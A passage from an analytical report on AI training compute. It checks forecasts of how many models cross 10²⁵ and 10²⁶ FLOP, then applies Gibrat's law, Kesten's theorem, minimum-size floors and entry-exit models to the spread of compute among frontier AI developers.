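Both studies also tested their methods on past data. Kumar and Manning's model gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. This was an easy test, since they had set the size of the largest 2024 model to match the database. In Epoch AI's harder test, its method missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of 5 across the four highest thresholds when using data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when using data up to 2019. An error of 5 is large for a threshold that only a handful of models cross in a year, though Epoch AI considers the two-year result fairly good.

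### How the forecasts have done

The forecasts for the lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, look accurate up to mid-2025. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes used at least that much compute, and another 22 that it thinks used less but can't rule out. In November 2026 the list still ended with models from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to about 45 at the end of 2025, so it would have been in the low thirties in mid-2025. Their median for the end of 2026 is about 77, but there is no comparable count to check it against.

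The count depends on how one treats later refinements of a model. Epoch AI's forecast counts a model and its refinements as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once. But its list includes OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately, although both probably build on a model similar to GPT-4o, which is also on the list.

Fewer models probably crossed the higher threshold in 2025 than either median predicted. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, came later in the year. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, October 2025) reports that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. "A few" would be at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval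 of 3 to 11 and well below Epoch AI's 10.

One reason is that the largest runs stopped growing for a time. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue its trend with GPT-5, but GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first and main stage of training. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025 and also needed them for experiments and for serving customers. Companies had meanwhile found that they could improve models more cheaply through further training after pretraining. Josh You expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

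Estimates from outside the companies suggest that it came sooner. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud at about 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40% of their peak speed. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model it describes as "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5". In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

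Even a long pause in the growth of the largest training run would not have refuted Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2026. If the largest run had stayed at Grok 4's size, the even spread would give about 15 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year. A largest run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would give about 20. Their 90% interval of 12 to 38 includes both.

### What developers no longer disclose

Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of their leading models. Epoch AI normally calculates training compute from these figures. Of the 33 models on its list, 9 have high-precision estimates and 14 have low-precision ones. It labels the other 10 speculative, and 8 of those have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included them because they perform well and their developers had enough chips.

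Epoch AI infers missing compute from benchmark scores where it can. It tested this method on models with known compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. With 11 models per factor of ten in compute, about 4 of a year's models would move across a threshold if every estimate were off by a factor of 2.2 in the same direction. Individual entries can also be unclear. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok-3 seven times higher, but its note on Claude Opus 4 suggests that the two were of comparable scale.

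Differing definitions of training compute add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's figure covers both pretraining and fine-tuning, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, whereas the outside discussion of GPT-5 concerns only pretraining. A model can therefore use less pretraining compute than its predecessor but more training compute in total.

The number of notable models is uncertain too. Epoch AI's median scenario assumes that the number with compute estimates grows by 18% a year, but Stanford HAI's count of all notable models fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Epoch AI had attributed an earlier decline mostly to delays in adding models to the database, and the counts for recent years may also rise as models are added. If they don't, Epoch AI's forecasts for the end of the decade are too high.

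The 25 numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list also show how combining several years can change the apparent exponent. Two of these models are within a factor of 3.2 of Grok-3's compute, 6 are within a factor of 10, and 19 are within a factor of 32. Given the 6, Zipf's law predicts 1.4 and 20 for the other two counts, which is close. But the list goes back to 2023, when GPT-4 was near the frontier with a twentieth of Grok-3's compute. If each year's models are spread evenly on a log scale below a frontier that rises steadily, the combined count grows with the square of the logarithmic distance from the top. This would give counts of 1.5 and 13.5, so the combined count can rise steeply even if no single year follows Zipf's law.

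## Proportional growth: what it predicts and whether developers follow it

Gibrat's law, the assumption that percentage growth does not depend on size, implies that the gaps between developers keep widening even when none of them has an advantage. The derivation starts from the growth equation with the random additions left out:

S(t+1) = A(t+1) × S(t).

Applying the equation year after year makes today's size the product of the starting size and every factor since. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

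ln S(t) = ln S(0) + ln A(1) + ln A(2) + … + ln A(t).

Suppose that each year's ln A is an independent draw with the same mean and the same variance, σ². The variances of independent draws add up, so

variance of ln S(t) = variance of ln S(0) + tσ².

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent draws with finite variance approaches a bell curve, whatever the distribution of a single draw. Log size changes by one such draw each year, so size approaches a lognormal distribution. The variance of log size grows by σ² every year, without limit.

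The table shows five labs that start with equal compute, with σ set to 0.3. In about two years out of three, a lab's growth factor is between 0.74 and 1.35 times the typical one, or between 3.0 and 5.4 if labs typically grow fourfold. The second and third columns assume that each lab draws a new growth rate every year, and the last two assume that each lab draws a rate once and keeps it. The log spread is the standard deviation of ln S.

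| Years | Log spread, new draws | Largest ÷ smallest | Log spread, lasting differences | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 2.7 | 0.60 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 4.8 | 1.50 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 9.1 | 3.00 | 1,100 |

The spread in log size across developers grows with the square root of time if each developer's growth rate is drawn afresh each period, but in proportion to time if some developers have a lasting growth advantage. Luck and lasting advantage therefore produce similar spreads after two years and very different ones after ten.

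On Epoch AI's median estimates, the log spread of compute among the five largest American developers was 0.34 at the end of 2024 and 0.42 a year later. Two years of random growth would also produce a spread of 0.42 if the developers had started with equal compute, but they did not. OpenAI already had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, the year xAI started.

Luck is a less plausible explanation for the gap between OpenAI and a developer such as Z.ai. If OpenAI grew steadily through 2025, it had about 820,000 H100e in the middle of the year, or 28 to 55 times as much as Z.ai. With σ = 0.3, two labs that started equal would need 15 to 22 years before a gap that large was even a two-standard-deviation event. Neither lab had existed that long, since OpenAI started in 2015 and Z.ai in 2019. With σ = 0.6, they would need only four to six years, so whether luck could explain the gap depends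 on how much growth rates really vary.

### How economists test the law on firms

The most direct test is a regression of growth on size:

ln(growth factor) = a + b × ln(size at the start) + random error.

Under Gibrat's law, b is zero. If b is positive, large firms tend to pull away, and if it is negative, small firms tend to catch up. At b = −0.2, a firm twice as large as another has a growth factor 13% lower, and at b = −1 the initial gap disappears within a year on average. Even a slightly negative b stops inequality from rising forever. With b = −0.2 and σ = 0.3, for example, the log spread levels off at 0.5.

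Economists typically find that small firms grow somewhat faster than large ones, while growth among large firms is close to proportional. In a 1987 study of American manufacturers, for example, Bronwyn Hall weakly rejected Gibrat's law for the smaller firms in her sample and accepted it for the larger ones.

Measurement error can produce a negative b even if growth has nothing to do with size. Suppose that two developers each have 400,000 chips, but an analyst credits one with 300,000 and the other with 500,000. Both grow fourfold, to 1.6 million, and this time the analyst gets both right. The first developer appears to have grown by a factor of 5.3 and the second by 3.2, so the one that looked smaller also seems to have grown faster. If the true b is zero and the errors in different years are independent, the regression will on average give

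b = −(variance of the errors) / (variance of measured log size).

Firms that disappear from the data cause a similar bias. A small firm that shrinks may close, whereas a large one that shrinks by the same percentage usually survives, so the small firms that remain tend to be the ones that grew.

Gibrat also assumed that the variance of growth rates is the same for firms of all sizes. Michael Stanley and co-authors found in 1996 that it falls with size among American manufacturers. The standard deviation of growth was roughly proportional to size to the power −0.15, so a firm ten times larger had a standard deviation about 30% smaller. Takayasu and colleagues note that some later studies support Gibrat's assumption, others find a decline like Stanley's, and results differ between countries.

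They explain the decline by treating a firm as a collection of parts that grow independently. If the parts are of similar size, good and bad luck largely cancel, and the growth of a firm with 100 parts is only a tenth as variable as that of a single part. If the sizes of the parts follow a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, less of the luck cancels because a few large parts dominate. An exponent of about 1.18 would reproduce Stanley's −0.15. If the exponent is below 1, the largest parts dominate so completely that adding more parts doesn't reduce the variability, and Gibrat's assumption holds.

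In most of the data that Takayasu and colleagues review, the distribution of log growth has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, which looks like a tent when the vertical axis is logarithmic. Most firms barely change in size in a given year, but a few change enormously. Growth more than three standard deviations from the average occurs in 1.4% of cases under this distribution, compared with 0.27% under a bell curve. In Takayasu and colleagues' own data on about a million firms, the tail was even heavier and followed a power law. A tent-shaped distribution has finite variance, so sizes still approach a lognormal, although this takes more years than under a bell curve.

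### Six growth rates

Epoch AI's year-end estimates allow the same tests for AI developers, but they give only six growth rates, two for OpenAI and one for each of the other four labs. The ranges in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's 90% intervals, assuming independent errors at the start and end of the year.

| Developer and year | H100e at the start | Growth factor | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
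| OpenAI, 2024 | 103,000 | 3.7 | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 384,000 | 4.5 | 3.1–6.7 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 420,000 | 3.8 | 1.7–8.3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 209,000 | 5.7 | 3.4–9.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025 | 248,000 | 4.0 | 1.7–9.3 |
| SpaceXAI, 2025 | 203,000 | 3.0 | 2.5–3.7 |

Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the two smallest labs at the start of 2025, had the highest and the lowest growth that year. A regression on the five growth rates for 2025 gives b = 0.00, as Gibrat's law predicts. This is very weak evidence for the law, because the 95% interval for b runs from −1.25 to 1.25. Within a year, the initial gaps in log size would reverse at the lower end of that interval and more than double at the upper end.

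The estimate also depends on how Epoch AI measured each lab. If OpenAI grew by a factor of 3.2, as its cloud spending implies, b is −0.22. Anthropic's growth factor of 5.7 comes from comparing a 2024 figure based on spending with a 2025 figure based on power. Its spending suggests that it had 730,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which would lower its growth factor to 3.5 and raise b to 0.31. The two companies' cloud spending grew at similar rates that year, by a factor of 2.7 at Anthropic (from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion) and 2.4 at OpenAI.

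The estimated growth rates for two of the labs mostly reflect their parent companies' growth. Google's running fleet grew by a factor of 3.6 in 2025. Epoch AI extrapolated DeepMind's 2024 share back from 2025, which it calls "a fairly unprincipled guess", so DeepMind's estimated growth would be close to Google's regardless of what happened inside the company. Meta's fleet grew threefold, and the rest of its lab's estimated growth comes from an assumed rise in the lab's share, from 45% to 52%, and an allowance for rented chips.

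The growth rates for 2025 have a standard deviation of 0.23 in logs, which is the natural estimate of σ. With only five values, the 95% interval for σ would be about 0.14 to 0.67 even if every value were exact. The values are far from exact, and independent errors as large as Epoch AI's intervals suggest would alone produce a standard deviation of 0.36. All five labs may therefore have grown at the same rate in 2025, since a growth factor of 3.5 is within every range in the table.

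Measurement error should also have pushed b down. The average error variance for the end of 2024 is about 0.08, compared with a variance of 0.12 in the five median log sizes. If errors were independent from year to year, proportional growth would therefore give a b of around −0.7. The bias is probably much smaller, because errors in guesses such as DeepMind's share carry over from one year to the next and largely cancel in the growth rate.

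Epoch AI's choice of developers biases the data in the same direction as measurement error. It started with the American developers it believed had the most compute in 2025–2026, so a lab that was small in 2024 appears only if it then grew very fast. A developer with 30,000 H100e at the end of 2024 would have needed twentyfold growth to match SpaceXAI a year later. If it had grown fourfold, like the typical lab in the table, it would have ended with 120,000 and would be missing from the table.

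More years of data would help less than a wider range of developer sizes. Ten growth rates, two for each lab, would narrow the interval for b to roughly ±0.5 if growth varied as much as it did in 2025. Detecting a b of −0.2 with reasonable confidence would take about 90 growth rates from labs as similar in size as these five. If the sample included companies ranging in size from Z.ai to OpenAI, perhaps ten would be enough, because the effect of size on growth would be much larger than the random differences.

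There are too few estimates to test whether large labs grow more steadily, but one case suggests why they might. SpaceX brought a second cluster of 110,000 Nvidia chips, or about 278,000 H100e, into use at its Colossus 2 site by April 2026. If the whole cluster had been running at the end of December, SpaceXAI's growth factor for 2025 would have been 4.4 instead of 3.0. The same cluster would have raised OpenAI's from 4.5 to 5.3. Developers add computing power in large blocks, and each block has less effect on the growth rate of a developer that already has many. Annual growth rates for smaller labs therefore depend partly on whether a cluster came into use just before or just after the end of the year.

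### Do longer lead times slow large developers?

There are also reasons to expect b to differ from zero. Epoch AI has argued that growth in compute will slow as projects become larger, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. According to Epoch AI, investors don't know how profitable much larger systems will be, so they prefer to expand in stages and look at the returns from each stage before paying for the next. Each stage also takes longer than the last because it runs into new physical constraints.

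| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

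Epoch AI illustrated the effect of longer lead times with OpenAI, whose compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

The argument implies a rough value for b. The five labs typically grew by a factor of 4.1 in 2025, and at that rate tenfold growth takes 1.6 years. If a lab ten times larger needs an extra year to grow tenfold, its annual growth factor is 2.4, which corresponds to b = −0.23. Epoch AI allows that the true effect may be only four months for each tenfold increase, which would make b = −0.10. With σ = 0.3, these values of b imply that the log spread would eventually level off between about 0.5 and 0.7.

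Lead times of this length would have had little visible effect in 2025. DeepMind had about twice as much compute as SpaceXAI at the start of the year, so with b = −0.23 its growth factor should have been 15% lower than SpaceXAI's. Epoch AI's estimates are much too uncertain to reveal a difference of that size.

Some of the constraints also affect developers of every size. If the world needs new chip factories, a small lab waits for chips just as a large one does, and their relative sizes stay the same. Only delays that depend on a lab's own size, such as the time it takes to build a campus for a single customer, make b negative. A slowdown at OpenAI as it grows is therefore weak evidence against Gibrat's law, because other developers may be slowing at the same time.

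Current plans imply slower growth in capacity over the next few years. OpenAI tripled its electrical capacity in both 2024 and 2025. It now expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5 times a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028, so its annual growth factor falls from 3.6 to 1.9 and then 1.6. The later figures are likely to rise, though, since Anthropic still has time to sign more contracts for 2028.

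Large developers can shorten their lead times by dividing an expansion among several sites. The data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic are at five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts each, which can be built in parallel. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies also looked for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts as gigawatt projects fell behind schedule in 2026. A 30-megawatt site full of Nvidia's GB200 chips provides about 36,000 H100e. This was 2% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, so small sites can fill a gap but can't sustain threefold or fourfold annual growth. One such site would have more than doubled Z.ai's compute.

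### Does revenue favour the largest developers?

Reinvesting revenue in compute could push b the other way if larger labs earn more per chip than smaller ones or can invest a larger share of what they earn.

The figures fitted this description at the end of 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion and the combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI at $30 billion, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI had 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.3 times as much revenue.

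The advantage lasted less than a year. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. Part of Anthropic's lead comes from its accounting, since it books all the revenue from its models on other companies' clouds. OpenAI has estimated that its own accounting rules would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about a quarter, which would still leave Anthropic ahead. You and Bye suggest that the surge may have come from coding agents, which became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The loop seems to have favoured the smaller lab because its product was more successful.

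Revenue affects compute quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion, according to Rijo, and spent nearly $10 billion on compute. It went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it bought so much compute at short notice. It had committed $895.4 billion to future compute, or about 22 years of spending at the third quarter's rate.

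A developer can borrow to expand before it has the revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders provided $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. They expect to be repaid from Anthropic's future lease payments, and two much larger companies reduced their risk. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, and Google supported the data-centre leases. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest block of debt with Broadcom's support and 8.5% on the part without it, although that part would also be repaid last.

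This kind of borrowing weakens the link between a lab's current size and its growth, at least near the top. Broadcom and its partners plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs in the same way by 2028. A developer without a supplier willing to guarantee its debts would have to pay more or grow more slowly. Growth could then be roughly proportional among the leading labs while smaller developers fall behind, and a regression on five leading labs would not detect that gap.

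Despite its higher revenue, Anthropic does not yet have more planned compute than OpenAI. Anthropic had signed agreements for at least 14.8 gigawatts since October 2025, on top of one or two gigawatts secured earlier, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. OpenAI was aiming for 30 gigawatts by 2030.

### Are the growth rates independent?

Gibrat's derivation requires each developer's luck to be independent from year to year. The spread between developers also depends on whether their luck is independent of one another's, which it may not be, because they share a chip supply. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips manufacturers sell each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. In 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited chip production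 across the industry.

A shortage changes developers' relative sizes only if it slows some more than others, which can happen because they use different chips and obtain them in different ways. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200, which affected OpenAI far more than DeepMind, since Google mainly uses its own TPUs. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. DeepMind and Anthropic both use TPUs, so their growth rates are probably somewhat correlated. The price of a GPU-hour also rose by about 30% in 2026, which hurts labs that rent their chips more than labs whose parent companies own them.

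Rentals between developers, such as Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, also break the assumption of independence. With no other growth, moving that site's 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would have raised Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 by 24% and cut SpaceXAI's by 46%. Anthropic would have gone from having 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI to having 4.4 times as much. If the two labs grew independently with σ = 0.23, a change in their ratio that large in one year would be 2.5 standard deviations.

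Such a transfer may also be temporary. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that lasts until May 2029, but either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice, according to 龙. In Gibrat's model, later growth builds on every gain and nothing pulls the developer back, whereas a cancelled lease would reverse a gain within months.

By contrast, growth that persists from year to year makes inequality rise faster than Gibrat's law predicts. Anthropic's compute spending has grown by about four times a year since 2023 and OpenAI's by about three, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The difference could reflect a lasting advantage, but it could easily be luck. If σ = 0.3 and each lab's growth is drawn independently each year, two labs would drift at least that far apart over three years about one time in four. Anthropic's growth has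 also been uneven. Its spending rose nearly sixfold in 2024, from $433 million, and less than threefold in 2025, then more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026.

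## How additive noise, a floor or new entrants produce a power law

Under purely proportional growth, the gaps between developers keep widening, partly because an unlucky developer can shrink towards zero relative to the others. A small change at the bottom of the distribution is enough to stop the widening and turn the top from a lognormal into a power law. The change could be that developers receive some compute regardless of their size, that they cannot fall below a minimum, or that new developers replace those that fail.

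### Kesten's theorem

Kesten's theorem concerns the growth equation with additions, S(t+1) = A(t+1) × S(t) + B(t+1). It assumes that each year's A and B are a fresh draw, independent of earlier years. Inoua (2016), in *Speculation and Power Law*, sets out its conditions in full. For positive A and B, the main ones are these:

- The average of ln A is below zero, so a typical developer would shrink without the additions.
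- A sometimes exceeds 1.
- Some positive number ζ satisfies E[A^ζ] = 1, where E stands for the average, and extreme values of A are rare enough that E[A^ζ × ln A] is finite.
- B is not too heavy-tailed, meaning that E[B^ζ] is finite.

There are also two technical conditions. The possible values of ln A must not all be multiples of one number, and A and B must not be linked in such a way that a developer of one particular size always stays at that size. If all this holds, sizes settle into a stationary distribution from any starting point, and for large x

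P(S > x) ≈ C × x^(−ζ), where C is a constant.

The equation for ζ follows from requiring the tail to stay the same from one year to the next. Suppose the chance of exceeding x this year is k × x^(−ζ). Additions make almost no difference to a very large developer, so it exceeds x next year if its size this year is above x/A. The chance of this, averaged over A, is k × x^(−ζ) × E[A^ζ]. The tail therefore stays the same only if E[A^ζ] = 1. Gabaix calls this Champernowne's equation, because David Champernowne derived it in his 1937 doctoral dissertation.

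The first two conditions ensure that the equation has a positive solution. E[A^ζ] equals 1 when ζ is zero. As ζ rises, E[A^ζ] falls at first because the average of ln A is negative, but the values of A above 1 eventually make it rise again, so it returns to 1 at a single positive ζ. If A never exceeded 1, E[A^ζ] would stay below 1, and the tail could be as thin as an exponential.

A simple example shows why the result is a power law. Suppose a developer's size doubles with probability 1/5 each year and otherwise halves. The chance of n doublings in a row is 1 in 5ⁿ, and they multiply its size by 2ⁿ. As runs get longer, their probability falls exponentially while the size they produce grows exponentially. *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes* (Troude and Sornette, 2025) traces the power law to this balance. Unbroken runs alone would give an exponent of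 2.3, but runs that include a few bad years make large sizes somewhat more common. Counting both, the developer has a 1 in 4 chance of ever reaching twice its starting size and a 1 in 16 chance of ever reaching four times. Each doubling of the target divides the chance by four, so ζ = 2. This value also satisfies the equation, since 1/5 × 2² + 4/5 × (1/2)² = 1.

Without additions, the developer would have its best run once and then dwindle to nothing. Additions keep bringing it back for another attempt. Sornette and Cont, in *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero*, show that the stationary distribution therefore has the same exponent as the largest size a developer would ever reach on its own. (In the doubling example, every step is a factor of 2, so the tail would move in steps around the power law. The technical condition on ln A excludes such cases.)

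If A is lognormal, the exponent has a simple formula. Let ln A have mean −m and variance s². Then

E[A^ζ] = exp(−mζ + s²ζ²/2),

which equals 1 when

ζ = 2m / s².

A faster typical decline makes the tail thinner, and more variable growth makes it heavier. The formula also works roughly for other distributions if the yearly changes are small. Sornette and Cont simulated a process in which A is equally likely to take any value between 0.48 and 1.48. The exact equation gives ζ = 1.47, which their simulation matched, and the lognormal formula gives 1.36. (The approximate formula printed in their paper lacks the factor of 2 and would give 0.68.)

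### Relative size and the share of additions

Raw compute fails the theorem's first condition, because fourfold annual growth puts the average of ln A at about 1.4, and it must be below zero. Forbes and Grosskinsky (2021) explain in *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis* that sizes growing like this approach a lognormal distribution, which the additions don't affect to a first approximation.

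The theorem can therefore apply only to relative size, so S now stands for a developer's size divided by the average. A becomes the developer's growth factor divided by that of the average, and B becomes the developer's addition divided by next year's average.

Additions then have to grow as fast as average compute to have the same effect. If average compute quadruples in a year, a typical grant must rise from 10,000 H100e to 40,000. Sornette and Cont show that a power law can form among growing sizes as long as the additions grow faster than a typical member would without them.

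Measuring size relative to the average also ties A to B. The average relative size is 1 every year by definition. If b is the average addition, then

1 = E[A] × 1 + b, so E[A] = 1 − b.

For a lognormal A, E[A] = exp(−m + s²/2). Setting this equal to 1 − b gives m = s²/2 − ln(1 − b), and putting m into the formula for ζ gives

ζ = 1 − 2 ln(1 − b) / s².

Here b is the share of the group's year-end compute that came from additions. With b = 0.05 and s = 0.5, ζ is 1 + 0.103/0.25, or about 1.4. Raising s to 1 lowers ζ to about 1.1.

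| Share from additions, b | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 2.14 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 5.96 | 2.79 | 1.45 |

The exponent ζ is close to 1, the value in Zipf's law, when additions are small and growth is highly variable. It is always above 1, because E[A] is below 1 whenever additions are positive. Inoua proves, without assuming a lognormal distribution, that ζ is above 1 if E[A] is below 1 and exactly 1 if E[A] = 1.

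The share b affects the exponent only through A, because B does not appear in the equation E[A^ζ] = 1. Doubling every addition and leaving A alone would double every developer's size and the average, so relative sizes and ζ would stay the same. The share b can rise only if existing developers grow more slowly relative to the average, and this slower growth makes the tail thinner.

*The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) gives a closely related result for a model in which every city exchanges residents with every other. The exponent is 1 + J/σ², where J is the rate of exchange and σ² measures the variability of growth. For small b, the formula above has the same form, 1 + 2b/s². In the city model, a large city sends out more people than it receives, so exchange reduces inequality. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 had the opposite effect, because it moved compute from a smaller lab to a larger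 one.

Epoch AI's estimates are too few to show whether the five labs meet the first condition even in relative terms. Their combined compute grew by a factor of 4.2 in 2025. Dividing each lab's growth by this factor gives ratios above 1 for Anthropic and OpenAI and below 1 for the other three. The logs of these ratios average −0.016, with a standard error of 0.10. With their standard deviation of 0.23, this average implies ζ = 0.6, but lowering the average by one standard error would put ζ above 4, and raising it by the same amount would make ζ negative, which would mean no power law. Fixing b does not help much, because s is also uncertain. With b = 0.05, the 95% interval for s of 0.14 to 0.67 gives exponents from 6.2 down to 1.2.

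### A minimum size

A lower limit has much the same effect as regular additions. In the simplest version, a developer whose relative size falls below the limit returns to it at once. Its log size then follows a random walk that drifts downwards but can't stay below the limit, which theorists call a reflecting barrier. Sornette and Cont show that E[A^ζ] = 1 determines the exponent in this case too. The effect of regular additions instead grows gradually as a developer's relative size falls. An addition of 5% of the average increases the size of a developer at 1% of the average about sixfold, but increases the size of one at ten times the average by only about 0.5%.

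Gabaix derives a formula that does not mention growth rates. If sizes above the limit follow a Pareto distribution, their average is the limit multiplied by ζ/(ζ − 1). Solving for ζ gives

ζ = 1 / (1 − floor/mean).

A floor at 10% of the average gives an exponent ζ of 1.11, and a floor at 50% gives 2. A very low floor gives an exponent close to 1, which is how Gabaix explained Zipf's law for cities.

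Sornette and Cont warn that the floor determines the exponent in Gabaix's formula only because the average size is fixed, which forces growth above the floor to adjust. Pakes (2008), in *Tails of Stopped Random Products*, shows that the formula is an approximation for small steps and a weak downward drift. In his counterexample, upward steps in log size have an exponential distribution. If those steps average 0.25 and the true exponent is 1.5, the formula gives 1.8. More than a third of the members are then at the floor at any time, so the sizes do not form a single Pareto distribution. AI developers' steps are not small either, since one new cluster can add half as much compute as a lab already has.

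The formula also assumes a very large number of developers. Gabaix describes a correction by Malcai and colleagues for small groups, where the total limits how large any member can be. With 20 developers and a floor at 10% of the average, the corrected exponent is about 0.65 instead of 1.11. An exponent below 1 is possible here because the distribution has an upper limit.

The floor cannot be estimated from Epoch AI's data on five labs, because the list covers only the largest labs and doesn't show how small a developer can be. Using the smallest of the five, SpaceXAI, as the floor would give ζ = 2, since it had half the average compute at the end of 2025.

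### Exit and replacement

Entry and exit can produce a power law without any additions to existing developers. In the simplest case, every developer starts at size 1 and grows at a steady rate g, with no randomness in growth. Each has the same chance δ per unit of time of closing and being replaced by a new one. To exceed size x, a developer must survive for at least ln(x)/g. The chance of this is exp(−δ × ln(x)/g), which equals x^(−δ/g), so the power-law exponent ζ is δ/g.

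William Reed added random growth to this mechanism in 2001. In the version with continuous time, ζ is the positive solution of

(v²/2) × ζ(ζ − 1) + gζ − δ = 0,

where v is the volatility of growth and g is the average growth rate of surviving developers, measured relative to the size of new entrants. The first two terms are the rate at which growth pushes developers into the tail, and δ is the rate at which exit removes them. With v = 0.5 and g = 0.05, an exit rate of 5% a year gives ζ = 1, 10% gives 1.24 and 20% gives 1.6. The full distribution has a power law at both ends, which is why Reed called it the double Pareto.

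Unlike Kesten's theorem, this mechanism does not require a typical developer to shrink. If g is 0.2 and v is 0.5, the log size of a typical survivor rises by 0.075 a year, but an exit rate of 20% still gives ζ = 1.

In *Zipf's law and maximum sustainable growth*, Malevergne, Saichev and Sornette (2010) let the number of entrants and their starting size change over time. They replace δ with the exit rate plus the growth rate of the number of entrants. In their model, Zipf's law holds exactly when the average growth of existing firms, after losses from exit, equals the growth of total investment in new firms. If existing firms grow faster than that, ζ is below 1. For ordinary firms, they estimate an exit rate of 4–6% a year and a volatility of 30–50%, which gives exponents between 0.7 and 1.3. Published measurements range from 0.8 to 1.2.

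This balance would be hard to maintain in an industry that grows fourfold a year. Suppose surviving labs quadruple their compute every year while the starting size of new labs only doubles. With a volatility of 0.3, an exit rate of 5% and a 10% annual rise in the number of entrants, ζ would be about 0.23, and the oldest labs would hold nearly all the compute. Malevergne and colleagues explain that with an exponent this low, the power law would hold only up to a size that increases with the industry's age.

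In a 2007 model by Erzo Luttmer, entrants keep up with existing firms because they copy them imperfectly and so start at a fraction of their size. The AI equivalent would be investors who decide how much compute a new lab needs by looking at what its rivals have. Herbert Simon's 1955 model fits AI less well. Applied to compute, it would give each new chip a small probability π of founding a new developer and otherwise assign it to an existing one in proportion to size. The exponent is 1/(1 − π), which is close to 1 when π is small. But because new developers always start with a single chip, their number has to grow as fast as total compute, as Gabaix points out. If total compute quadrupled every year, the number of developers would have to quadruple too.

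Malevergne and colleagues also criticise Gabaix's derivation of Zipf's law. His basic model has a fixed set of members that all start at the same time, so their average growth equals the growth of the total. When firms enter and exit, these two growth rates can differ, and dividing every size by the same average does not remove the difference. The same objection applies to the formula ζ = 1 − 2 ln(1−b)/s², which is valid for a fixed group of developers that all receive additions. If the additions come mainly from new labs, the quadratic equation is more suitable.

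### What the additions would be for AI developers

Nobody appears to have measured how much of developers' compute comes from additions in the model's sense, meaning amounts that do not depend on the compute a developer already has.

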